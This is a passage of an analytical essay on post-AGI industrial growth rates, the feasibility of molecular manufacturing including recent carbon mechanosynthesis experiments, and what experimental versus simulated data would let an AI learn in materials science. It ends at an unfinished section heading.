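If robots could build laboratories, the number of experiments running at once might grow very quickly. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, replaces human workers with robots and computers, and assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. With 2017 production methods, output would double about once a year, or closer to once every two years without fossil fuels. Growth from today's starting point would be slower at first, and electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time.

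Binder shortens the time from a year to a few weeks by redesigning the power supply. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, he calculates how long a power system takes to generate the energy used to make it. If this time is *τ*, the system cannot double in less than about 0.69*τ*, even if nothing else limits its growth. For panels at today's large solar power stations, *τ* is about a year, mainly because makers build them to survive outdoors for decades.

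Binder's solar panels need to last only one year. They are thin plastic films, like the sheeting farmers spread over soil, with light-absorbing layers half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Iron-air batteries supply power at night, and a power line carries the system's electricity 1,000 kilometres. The whole system generates as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Once he includes the factories and the time needed to build them, this system's shortest possible doubling time is 16 days. His other designs take 9 to 23 days, and factories as heavy as today's would raise the figure to about a month.

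The estimate assumes abundant robot labour, very short waits between production steps and some technology that nobody yet makes at scale. A catalyst in the batteries has lasted hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year, or nearly 9,000 hours. The estimate therefore assumes that some difficult materials research will succeed. The short design lifetimes make that research easier, because an oven at 85°C can reproduce a year of decay in about four days if the activation energy is 0.7 eV. Binder also relied on the AI model Claude to size the factories and estimate how long each would take to build.

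Binder's doubling times are limits set by energy, and other industries could be slower. He thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and computer chips, which have longer supply chains. Laboratory instruments probably belong with these, since an electron microscope needs precise lenses, detectors and electronics. Physical limits also slow some steps. Refining copper takes about a week, because a stronger current makes the metal grow in branches, and some furnaces must be warmed gently for one to two weeks so their linings do not crack.

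A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thinks Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because a limit on energy cannot show that people would build the system or that every part would work. Binder answers one version of the doubt by arguing that regulation in one country would push the robots into another. That is a reason to expect somebody to try, but it doesn't support doubling in weeks.

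Other estimates of growth vary widely. *The industrial explosion* also estimates that robot factories would copy themselves about once a year at first, and that nanotechnology would eventually do so in days or weeks, partly by analogy with living things. One reader of the paper suggested growing biological robots from small creatures that multiply as quickly as fruit flies, while another thought its estimates were systematically too slow for a superintelligence. In an essay for Epoch AI, Denain and Ho call growth rates in nature alone weak evidence about what AI could build. Fruit flies show that a complex machine can reproduce in days, but not that one which also makes furnaces or microscopes could do so.

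When materials experiments can run side by side, it matters a great deal whether the number of laboratories doubles every month or every year. One laboratory working at the A-Lab's 2023 pace would need about 310 years to try all of GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals. If the number of laboratories started at one and doubled every year, they would finish in a little under eight years; if it doubled every month, they would finish in about 11 months. But a series of 500 day-long experiments, each depending on the last, would take 500 days at either rate.

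## Whether molecular manufacturing is possible, and how far it has come

If molecular manufacturing is impossible, more laboratories would not help anyone develop it. Nobody doubts that better alloys are possible, but scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether molecular manufacturing is, and for most of that time they had almost no experiments to draw on. In 2026 a Canadian company reported placing carbon atoms, two at a time, at chosen positions on a silicon surface. Researchers can use its results to check some of the old predictions and estimate how much work remains.

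### What cells prove and what they leave open

Machines that build molecules to a plan, and then build more machines, break no law of physics, because living cells already contain them. The ribosome, for example, joins amino acids in the order that genetic instructions specify. In a fast-growing bacterium it adds about 20 a second and makes a mistake roughly once in every few thousand. Other proteins rotate, pump ions or walk along tracks, and some bacteria can copy themselves in about 20 minutes.

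Evolution has tried only a small fraction of the possible designs. Every change has to start from a living organism and leave its offspring able to survive, so no species could switch from protein to diamond. Cells also do their chemistry in water, which rules out many strong materials. Engineers have neither restriction, which is a good reason to expect that people could build some molecular machines that cells cannot. But cells are weak evidence about whether the stiff machines Drexler proposed would work in a vacuum, because cells depend on water and flexible parts.

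Drexler's 1992 treatise *Nanosystems*, which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT, tries to fill this gap with calculations. It describes a factory that would fit on a desk and contain no living parts. Conveyors would bring in molecules, tiny arms would press them together at exact positions, and larger devices would join the pieces into bigger ones. He expected the factory to be very productive, because a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often.

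The arms would have to be stiff, because heat makes everything at this scale shake. The typical distance between an arm's tip and its intended position is

*σ* = √(*kT*/*k*<sub>s</sub>),

where *k*<sub>s</sub> is the arm's stiffness, *T* the temperature and *k* Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would typically be off by 0.02 nanometres in any one direction. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so this arm would rarely reach the wrong atom. It would be off by more than 0.1 nanometres about a millionth of the time, and doubling its stiffness would reduce that to a few trillionths. An arm 100 times softer would typically be off by 0.2 nanometres, which is too much. This is why Drexler's designs rely on diamond and similar materials.

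### Smalley's fingers

The best-known critic of these designs was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, and so sticky that the atoms would not come off them. He and Drexler later argued about this in letters, which appear in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

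Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. They would hold whole molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, he added, don't need fingers either. Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but he thought they could do it only in water, where nobody can make silicon crystals, steel or most of the other materials that modern technology needs. Precise chemistry of this kind without water, he said, would take a kind of chemistry "that has eluded us for centuries".

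Drexler answered that controlling the molecules' positions could replace much of what water and enzymes do. A machine can keep two reactive molecules apart until they are meant to react, then bring them together at the right angle. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and he expected the list of reliable reactions to be "very, very short".

Smalley's argument about fingers applies to a machine Drexler had not proposed. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* that Smalley misunderstood key aspects of the idea. The objection that the list of workable reactions is short is much stronger. Moriarty thinks Drexler chose his example in *Nanosystems* carefully and cleverly, but has never understood why people claim the method would extend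 to practically every element. General arguments cannot show how long the list is, so chemists have to find and test the reactions.

### Heat, surfaces and stray molecules

The British physicist Richard Jones accepts that cells prove advanced nanotechnology is possible. According to Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, he also regards stiff, diamond-like machines as feasible, at least in theory. His objections in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* are about whether such machines would work in practice.

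One problem is that real surfaces often rearrange themselves. Some small diamond clusters, for example, form an outer layer of carbon that resembles graphite. Designers draw tiny gears by giving every atom the right number of bonds, and they assume that the gear will keep its shape. A gear a few nanometres across is mostly surface, so rearrangement could ruin it. One of Jones's readers suggested that a graphite layer might be useful because it would change the friction, but a designer would still have to know in advance that it would form.

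Jones also thinks *Nanosystems* underestimates friction. Its figures were much too low where he could compare them with detailed simulations of sliding diamond surfaces. The machines would have enormous internal surfaces and run very fast, so even slight friction might heat them enough to rearrange those surfaces. The heat from the chemistry alone looks manageable. Drexler's factory would have to place about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> pairs of carbon atoms to make a kilogram of product in 10,000 seconds. If each placement released 2 eV, the total would be about 800 watts, similar to a toaster. Friction would add an amount of heat that nobody can measure until someone builds the parts.

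Jones agrees that *Nanosystems* correctly calculates thermal shaking for a single arm, but he doubts that this is enough, because the arm's supports and every other part would shake too. The motor is a particular worry because Drexler's design moves electric charge across tiny gaps, and the current would change greatly if a gap widened or narrowed by even a fraction of an atom's width. A participant in the online discussion *The hard limits of hard nanotech* replies that microscopes have positioned single atoms at room temperature for decades. This shows that precise positioning is possible despite shaking, but the microscopes are large machines on heavy supports, so the example doesn't fully settle whether a machine whose parts are all tiny could do the same.

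The remaining physical objection is contamination. A single water or oxygen molecule could react with an exposed arm and damage it permanently, yet the factory would have to take in raw materials. Cells have pumps that select particular molecules, but these work by bending, and they sometimes let the wrong molecule through. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two leading advocates of diamond machines, replied to a later article by Jones in a 2008 letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*. They called several of his points well-known research challenges, "not showstoppers", and said the gears would sit inside sealed housings. That would protect the gears, but materials would still need a way through the seal. Another of Jones's readers suggested the more practical step of purifying the supplies with ordinary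 equipment outside the factory.

These objections do not show that molecular manufacturing is impossible, and Jones did not say that they did. He said that if he were refereeing a $50 million proposal to develop it, he would reject the proposal but offer $2 million for preliminary studies. He also said that a 15-year timetable was not credible, and more than 15 years later, molecular manufacturing has still not been developed.

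At the request of the US Congress, the National Research Council gave an official opinion in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its review of federal nanotechnology research. After a workshop with experts, the committee concluded that people could calculate what such factories might do, but could not reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency they would eventually achieve. It recommended funding experiments that could be linked to the calculations. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (2024), Drexler calls the recommendations favourable and says they ran counter to the science politics of the time.

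### Ten months with diamond

Freitas and Merkle had already started the Nanofactory Collaboration, a small group that hoped to have commercial molecular factories by 2030. Almost all its published work was calculation. One paper examined a tool for placing two carbon atoms on diamond. Two germanium atoms in a carbon cage would hold the carbon atoms until they touched the surface.

The calculation used density functional theory (DFT) and predicted that the carbon pair would bond to the diamond easily, releasing about 3 eV. Pulling the tool away would take about 5 eV, which a machine could supply, but the carbon pair would have less energy if it came away with the tool than if it stayed on the diamond. In simulations, the tool left the pair behind only one time in five. A later study with a more detailed method found that the tool succeeded every time. The calculations also suggested that two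 of these tools would fuse if their tips met, so a factory would have to keep them apart.

Moriarty was sceptical about the plan but approved of the research, and his Nottingham group became the Collaboration's only experimental team. Its project began in 2008. After ten months of work on diamond, the group had a few poorly resolved images and had not placed any carbon. The researchers could not test the tool because they could not see the surface well enough to tell what had happened to it.

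The trouble came mostly from the microscope's tip. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged tip by pushing it gently into the surface, which coats it with silicon. Diamond is too hard for this, so they had to move the tip to a piece of metal to repair it, then move it back. Researchers can also make clean silicon surfaces easily, by passing a current through the sample to heat it to about 1,200°C and letting it cool. The group switched to silicon and had much more success, using a tip to mechanically flip surface atoms between two positions.

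This is good evidence for the view that experiments limit how fast the field advances. Researchers had done a great many careful calculations of how carbon would behave on diamond, but much less work on how to prepare a tip or check the result. A superintelligence might have thought of both problems, since diamond's hardness is well known. It would probably have chosen silicon sooner, but someone would still have had to learn how to work with the surface.

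### Turning the microscope upside down

The new work on silicon comes from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, and Freitas and Merkle are among its co-authors. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company paid for it. CBN Nano Technologies' most important advance was in the microscope.

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal needle over a surface. Electrons jump across the gap between them, and the current changes about tenfold when the gap changes by a tenth of a nanometre, which lets the microscope map individual atoms. The needle is a problem for chemistry because researchers rarely know exactly which atoms are at its tip or how they are arranged.

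Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this by swapping the positions of the needle and the workpiece. Their probe is a silicon pyramid with a flat top tens of nanometres across, and they build on that top. Below it is another piece of silicon with tall molecules scattered over it. When the probe passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the needle and produces an image of the flat top. To check their work or get a fresh tool, the researchers move the probe to another molecule.

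They make the flat top by heating the pyramid to 1,200°C for five minutes, and they can clean the same chip this way at least a dozen times. They previously tried to shape silicon probes inside the microscope, which took from a few hours to a month and gave unpredictable results. Better thinking about the equipment therefore saved a lot of laboratory time, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but the team apparently found this method after many failures with others.

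Each tool molecule has a rigid cage of carbon atoms and one germanium atom. Three legs attach it to the silicon below, and two carbon atoms stick up from the germanium, capped by a protective iodine atom. A post about the work on the website Somewhereville says the tool follows a design approach developed many years earlier, so the older calculations were useful, though on a different surface.

In their first demonstration, Barrera and colleagues used the tool to remove hydrogen atoms from the probe. Pressing the two sides together works because, according to their calculations, the energy barrier to moving the hydrogen falls from about 1.2 eV at a larger distance to zero as the tool approaches. The hydrogen then moves across, releasing about 2 eV. The reaction needs no heat or electric current and works at 4 kelvin (−269°C).

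The tool removed exactly one hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 first attempts and all 24 second attempts, but ten of those 51 atoms came from the wrong position. In the one complete failure, a tool apparently broke and the next approach went too deep, stripping hydrogen from a large area. The team then had to coat the chip with hydrogen again.

### Placing carbon

A molecular factory has to add atoms, which is harder to demonstrate than removing them. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they could add atoms repeatedly.

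The researchers start with a silicon surface covered in hydrogen, which keeps it from reacting. They use voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on either side of a groove between rows of silicon atoms, leaving two reactive sites. They then move the tool away from the building area and raise the voltage to remove its iodine cap. They line up the exposed carbon pair with the middle of the two sites, reduce the voltage to zero and bring the surfaces together. After each approach, they separate the surfaces and take an image, then go 0.05 nanometres closer on the next approach, until something changes.

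When the approach succeeds, the end carbon atom bonds to the silicon. Pulling back breaks the bond between the germanium and the other carbon atom, and the pair settles across the groove, attached at both ends. The same steps can place another pair beside it, or add two more carbon atoms to the first pair to make a chain of four. Chemists had never reported this four-carbon structure on silicon. Cowie and colleagues identify the products by comparing their images with simulations and observing how the tool's own images change when it loses its carbon.

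The researchers placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, using 18 carbon atoms. They also built two four-carbon chains side by side, with these success rates:

| Step | Successes | Success rate | 95 per cent confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
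| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

These results partly answer Smalley's objection. The reactions happen in a vacuum, with no enzyme or liquid, and usually produce what the researchers want. But very few reactions are known to be reliable so far, and the last step gives some support to his worry about unwanted reactions. The same wrong carbon structure formed repeatedly in that step, perhaps because the new carbon reacted with the finished chain next to it. Such failures may be more common in more crowded structures.

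The carbon structures stayed unchanged for as long as the team watched them, which was days or weeks for the pairs. But in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report the kind of rearrangement Jones warned about. When they removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind sometimes formed new bonds with each other, even at 4 kelvin. A designer would have to predict these changes or discover them by experiment.

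### A prediction that was too close and one that worked

The carbon tool works only if the germanium–carbon bond breaks before the new silicon–carbon bond. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the germanium–carbon bond takes 5.20 eV to break and the silicon–carbon bond takes 5.14 eV, which slightly favours the wrong result, in which the carbon leaves with the tool. But the 0.06 eV difference is too small to be a reliable guide, and in the experiments the germanium–carbon bond nearly always broke first. A fuller simulation of the whole movement agrees with the experiments.

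The surface matters as well as the tool. On bare silicon without the hydrogen coating, Blue and colleagues found that the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled out a silicon atom. To make a tool that would always remove silicon, they shortened its legs and replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which strengthened the bond by nearly 0.3 eV. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, roughly the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

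In this case, a simple calculation led to a better tool because the energy difference was large enough. A superintelligence that chose its tools this way should try far fewer that fail than people do, though some products may require steps where the energy difference is too small for a simple calculation to be reliable.

Even 163 successes in a row leave some doubt about the error rate. A tool that failed 1.8 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 163 attempts without a failure. At that failure rate, 100 uses in a row would all succeed only about 16 per cent of the time. The demonstrations so far are much shorter, and the largest pattern made with this tool consists of about ten missing silicon atoms.

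### From 18 atoms to a gram

Multiplying the four success rates for the carbon chains gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing all four steps without a mistake. If each step succeeded 95 per cent of the time, a 100-step product would come out right only 0.6 per cent of the time, and a useful machine part might need thousands of steps.

Error correction would help a great deal. When the redesigned tool accidentally left a loose silicon atom on the surface, Blue and colleagues could remove it with another tool. Suppose 5 per cent of steps fail, and the operator can undo nine in ten of those failures and try again. The chance of completing 100 steps then rises from 0.6 per cent to about 59 per cent. The remaining failures, like the one that stripped a large area of hydrogen, would ruin the product.

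A factory could also make small parts, test them and throw away the bad ones. If each step worked 99.9 per cent of the time, about 37 per cent of parts with 1,000 steps would be perfect, which might be good enough. At 95 per cent, even a part with 100 steps would take about 170 attempts for each success. The factory would also have to inspect the parts quickly, whereas CBN's microscope takes an image after every approach.

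The number of atoms is a far bigger obstacle. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> atoms, so making it two atoms at a time takes about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> placements. One microscope making a placement every second would need nearly 800 trillion years. Each tool also currently works only once, so unless someone found a way to reload them, making that gram would use up about 20 grams of tool molecules.

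Drexler's plan deals with this by using many small, fast machines. He expects each to make about a million placements a second. Making a kilogram in 10,000 seconds would then take about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> machines. Nobody could build that many one by one, but if each machine could build another, one machine could become that many in about 51 doublings.

How long this took would depend mainly on the speed of the first machines. Suppose each contains ten million carbon atoms, placed two at a time, and only the placements take time. At one placement a second, a machine would copy itself in about 58 days, and 51 doublings would take eight years. At a million placements a second, the same 51 doublings would take about four minutes. Most of the difficulty is in building the first fast, reliable machine. Once it existed, reaching useful quantities could be quick, even though real machines would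 also need time for supplies, assembly and repairs.

CBN's work is still a long way from molecular manufacturing. The microscope that positions the tools is an ordinary large instrument, cooled with liquid helium. Nobody has used mechanosynthesis to build a moving part, let alone an arm that could hold a tool, and the carbon chains are only a first step towards a solid block of diamond-like material. Sceptics can no longer say, as they could in 2003, that nobody has shown the basic operation of placing carbon, but almost everything needed to turn that operation into a manufacturing process is still missing.

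### Starting with proteins

In 1981, Drexler first proposed a different route, which was to design proteins that would fold into molecular machines, then use these to build better ones. Designing proteins turned out to be very hard, and progress was disappointing for 40 years. In his 2024 essay, Drexler argues that AlphaFold and newer AI design programs have removed this obstacle. He says a long chain of developments remains, with several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the slow part again, with AI determining the speed of progress.

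Protein designers can tolerate many more failures than CBN can. If each design had an independent 10 per cent chance of binding its target molecule, a laboratory that tested 50 would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked. It could then put the gene for that protein into bacteria, which would make trillions of copies. CBN has to succeed again every time it places carbon. The protein route therefore starts with a cheap way to make machines in quantity, which the silicon route lacks.

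Its weakness is that a protein that binds a target is still far from a machine that builds things. Chemists have built a molecular arm that picks up and puts down a small piece of cargo when they change the acidity of the surrounding liquid, but it carries only one kind of cargo, and only between two fixed places. Proteins are also soft and mostly work in water. Drexler has suggested using the first machines to gain limited control over where molecules react, then using that control to make stiffer machines.

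Jones doubts that this handover is possible, because soft machines use water and random motion while hard ones have to exclude both. He wanted a concrete proposal for getting from one to the other. He is more hopeful about machines that stay soft. In notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2014), he favours approaches that copy biology, such as building with DNA. These might make very good medicines and catalysts, but they would do less to support forecasts that factories able to make almost anything will follow soon after superhuman AI.

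### Which steps need a laboratory

Drexler's view that design will be the slow part fits some of the remaining work. Choosing tool molecules looks like a design problem, at least when the energy differences are large. So does finding an order for adding atoms that leaves room for each new one. A superintelligence could also design the conveyors, motors and control systems in great detail before anyone could build them, and compare thousands of possible materials instead of settling on diamond.

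Other problems have appeared only in the laboratory. Barrera and colleagues found that once they coated the probe with hydrogen, only some of the tool molecules could image it well, and they do not know why. Some molecules also break during use, and the researchers cannot tell what has changed. A better theory might explain both problems, but someone would have to test it. The friction simulations that Jones used to argue against *Nanosystems* also need checking against real surfaces.

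Measuring very low error rates is laboratory work. To be 95 per cent confident that a step fails less than once in a million attempts, researchers need about three million attempts without a failure. At one attempt a minute, a single microscope would take nearly six years. A developer with a hundred microscopes could finish in three weeks. Each important change to the tool or surface might require another test.

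The hardest step to classify is building the first small arm that can replace the microscope. It is partly a design problem, because the arm has to be simple enough for crude tools to make and good enough to make a better one. But it would also take experiments, because each part would have to survive the operations that attach the next, and the builders would probably discover many unwanted reactions only by causing them. Neither Drexler nor his critics have estimated how many attempts this would take.

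## What data would be plentiful, what scarce, and who would control it

Every attempt to build a molecular arm would produce data, even if the arm didn't work. Somebody would have to decide which attempt came next, what to record and who could see the results. These decisions are part of the field's data regime, a term with no settled meaning. Chen and colleagues use it mainly for how much data is available to train a model. Here it also covers what the data cost, who chooses them and who holds them.

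A superintelligence working on materials could read what people have already recorded, run simulations, or order new measurements.

| | Human record | Simulation | Measurements ordered by an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Hundreds of thousands of crystal structures, but very few results for many other properties | More than 100 million calculations in one open dataset | From a few samples a day to about 1,000 in each laboratory |
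| Cost of one more result | Very little, if the owner allows access | Computer time | From a few dollars to several hundred |
| Main errors | Missing failures and missing details | Approximations that all the calculations share | Bad samples, and conditions peculiar to one machine |
| Who chooses | Thousands of researchers with different aims | Whoever runs the program | The AI, within limits set by its owner |

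### What the human record leaves out

Chemists rarely publish failed syntheses or materials that perform badly, as *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) points out. So if every published recipe for a compound heats it to between 500 and 600 degrees, a reader cannot tell whether chemists tried 700 degrees and failed or never tried it.

In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on old reaction records, including unpublished failures, and used it to choose conditions for making new vanadium selenites, a family of crystals. *Scaling Science* (2026) reports that the model's conditions worked 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for conditions chosen by human experts. Because the model also learned from successes, the comparison does not show how much the failures contributed.

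The lack of published failures may also affect how AI systems reason. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes work by Ding and Li in which language models could extend known results in simulated research, but consistently missed signs that they should abandon a hypothesis. The paper attributes this to the lack of failed tests in their training data, though there could be other reasons. People have had little incentive to write up failures, because it takes time and few colleagues want to read about them. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that language models have changed this by making failures worth publishing. An AI could certainly read large numbers of reports that chemists would ignore.

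Reports of successful experiments also often lack important details. Molybdenum disulphide is a semiconductor that can form sheets three atoms thick. Researchers usually grow it by heating molybdenum oxide and sulphur in a tube, where a gas carries the vapours to a flat surface. Correa, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis?*, checked 475 papers that used this method. Only about half gave the masses of the ingredients. The tube's dimensions appeared in 27 per cent and the distance from the ingredients to the surface in 16 per cent, although both affect how the vapour flows.

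Correa and colleagues found similar gaps in papers on making gold nanoparticles in boiling water. Only 7 per cent gave the acidity of the solution, which chemists have known to be important since the early 1950s. Some papers gave the hot plate's display reading, between 200 and 500°C, as the reaction temperature. A superintelligence would notice that mistake and could correct it, since water boils at about 100°C. It could not work out a tube's diameter if nobody had recorded it, though it might make a good guess from what laboratories usually buy.

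Haozhe Wang's group at Duke University had trouble with such recipes when growing two-dimensional semiconductors, because many published results depended on particular equipment, modifications and habits. In China Science Daily's *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, Sun (2026) describes how the group gave an AI system the published literature and details of its own furnace and gas supply. Wang's students had expected to spend several more months adjusting the settings, but the material grew at the first attempt with those the AI recommended.

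This is encouraging for people who think a good reader could get far more out of existing papers. Wenbin Kang of City University of Hong Kong told Sun that, if the result holds up, such a system could be orders of magnitude more efficient than one that learns by repeated trials. But the months saved are an estimate, and one success does not show how often the recommendations work. Another outside scientist wanted to see repeated successes and tests with other materials and equipment.

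The Duke group had more difficulty making an MXene, one of a family of very thin, layered compounds that usually contain a metal and carbon. The AI suggested replacing titanium tetrachloride, a toxic liquid that reacts violently in air, with a more stable powder. It then produced over 200 recipes, and the researchers ran about 25 experiments before their instruments detected the signal they were looking for. They still have to confirm the atomic structure. The laboratory had never made this material, which may be why it took more attempts.

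### Simulated data and the errors they share

Simulations have produced far more data than experiments. Among open databases of simulation results, the Materials Project has about 170,000 entries, OQMD about 1.2 million, and AFLOW about 3.5 million. OMat24, a dataset released in 2024 for training AI models, contains 110 million density functional theory (DFT) calculations.

A model trained on such calculations learns their errors along with everything else. Each calculated value is roughly

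calculated value = true value + shared error + random error.

With enough data, a model can average out random errors, but more data won't remove an error that all the calculations share. DFT tends to underestimate band gaps, and *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) warns that models trained on DFT results will do the same. A common form of DFT gives silicon a gap of about 0.6 eV, while the measured gap is 1.1 eV. A model trained on these results would reject silicon in a search for solar cell materials with gaps between 1.0 and 1.7 eV, even though most of the world's solar panels use it.

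A few good measurements can correct many calculations of this kind. Suppose someone has calculated the gaps of 100,000 related compounds, and the results are on average 0.5 eV too low, with individual errors scattered by about 0.2 eV around that average. Measuring 25 randomly chosen compounds would establish the average error to within about 0.2/√25 = 0.04 eV. Correcting all 100,000 results by that average would cut the typical error from 0.54 to 0.20 eV.

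Further measurements would then help much less. Measuring 2,500 compounds would establish the average error ten times more precisely, but the scatter of 0.2 eV would remain. To reduce it, a model would have to learn which properties of a compound make the calculation less accurate. Carvalho and colleagues trained such a model on measured gaps for 752 materials and roughly halved the error of a fast calculation. A superintelligence might need fewer measurements, because it could work out from theory which compounds would be most informative to measure.

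Very accurate calculations can also supply the corrections. *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a fast model could pass its hardest cases to a quantum computer and learn from the answers. Quantum computers cannot yet do this work. The approach also would not correct errors that come from differences between the simulated crystal and the real sample, so the designer would still need some measurements.

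### What AlphaFold learned from

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on measured protein structures, although people sometimes cite AlphaFold as a program that learned from simulation. Laboratories had measured the structures, mostly with X-rays, and deposited them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. The archive held about 170,000 structures when AlphaFold 2 appeared in 2020. Replacing them would cost about $17 billion, at a common estimate of $100,000 each. DeepMind also trained AlphaFold 2 on some predictions from an earlier version, which had itself learned from the measured structures.

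AlphaFold also uses an enormous number of protein sequences from living things. If two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing the same protein across many species gives clues about its shape. Materials scientists have no comparable data, because materials such as steel do not evolve from common ancestors.

In materials science, the closest equivalent to the protein structures AlphaFold learned from is the record of crystal structures. Song and colleagues counted about 357,000 distinct crystals in experimental databases, more than the number of proteins AlphaFold had. Data on other properties are much scarcer. A Japanese database lists the temperatures at which tens of thousands of materials become superconducting, but Carvalho and colleagues had reliable band gaps for only 752. For two-dimensional materials, *Large-Scale Integration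 of Experimental and Computational Data for 2D Materials* (2026) introduces X2DB, an open archive that combines results from thousands of papers and covers 370 materials that people have made.

There is no comparable archive of failed recipes, or of how most materials age. Building one would be harder than adding entries to the Protein Data Bank. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, but a steel bar's strength also depends on how it was heated and cooled, so an archive would have to record that history. Experimental datasets often lack it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering*.

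AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that an AI can find patterns that people have missed in measured data, but much weaker evidence that an AI could do the same for a property that hardly anyone has measured.

### Measurements made to order

An AI with a laboratory could build the missing archives itself. Carnegie Mellon University has a shared automated laboratory with 60,000 square feet of space and over 80 major instruments, and mobile robots carry samples between them. The chemist Edward Sargent and his colleagues have built seven self-driving laboratories for different kinds of chemistry. In one project they tested 30 catalysts in two hours. Huerta and colleagues report that the project found a record-setting catalyst in five weeks, compared with an estimated 60 weeks by conventional methods. People edited the software's model by hand during the project, so the result was not due to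 the AI alone.

The speed of these laboratories depends mainly on what they make. The laboratory that Fei and colleagues used for lithium chlorides made about seven samples a day, because each sample spent most of a day in a furnace. A robot at the University of Tokyo that makes paint samples can produce and measure nearly 1,000 a day. At these rates, the Tokyo robot could produce as many samples as the Protein Data Bank has entries, 170,000, in about six months, while the chloride laboratory would need about 70 years.

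This difference also affects the cost of each sample. In October 2026 the University of Arkansas' *Robots and AI Could Speed Search for Quantum Materials* announced a $3.4 million government grant for a robot-controlled materials laboratory. If a laboratory cost that much and ran for five years, each sample would cost about $2 at the Tokyo robot's pace and about $280 at the chloride laboratory's, before staff and ingredients. Both are cheap by past standards. Lookman and colleagues put the cost of older high-throughput methods at over $1 million for each new alloy, though that bought a finished alloy rather than a single sample.

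In *Scaling laws in machine learning on non-ideal experimental data enable inverse design*, the Tokyo group (Shizume, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how much a model improves with more experimental data. They used paints that cool a surface by reflecting sunlight and giving off infrared. Their robot mixed a polymer solution and extra solvent with up to five white powders, put drops of each mixture on a plate, dried them for an hour and measured how they absorbed light. It made 11,520 coatings with randomly chosen recipes. Many were patchy or lumpy, and the researchers deliberately kept these in the data.

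They trained three kinds of neural network on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 coatings. For all three, the error fell roughly as a power law,

error = *aD*<sup>−*β*</sup>,

where *D* is the number of coatings and *a* and *β* are constants. To halve the error, a laboratory needs 2<sup>1/*β*</sup> times as much data. If *β* were 0.5, for example, it would need four times as many coatings, so going from 10,000 to 40,000 would halve the error, and making 40,000 would take the robot about six weeks. If *β* were 0.25, it would need 160,000 coatings, which would take more than five months.

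Researchers had previously found such laws mostly in simulated or carefully selected data. The Tokyo result suggests that a developer could estimate the value of more data before paying for it, even when the samples are imperfect. Still, four dataset sizes are not many for fitting a curve, and the error cannot keep falling forever, because two coatings made from the same recipe are never quite identical.

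The three networks had almost the same *β*, so Shizume and colleagues concluded that the quantity and quality of the data mattered more than the kind of model. This may not apply to a superintelligence, because all three networks had to learn how paint affects light from the samples alone. A superintelligence would already know the physics of light and could start with a much smaller error.

The researchers then asked the networks to design a coating with a particular absorption pattern. Networks trained on more data generally produced better designs, but no design beat the best of the original 11,520 random samples. The models also have limited ability to predict how ingredients outside their training data will behave. Shizume and colleagues add that equipment built for one process is rarely useful for another, so building an archive of data on paints would do little to help build one for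 steels.

### How the data would change under each view

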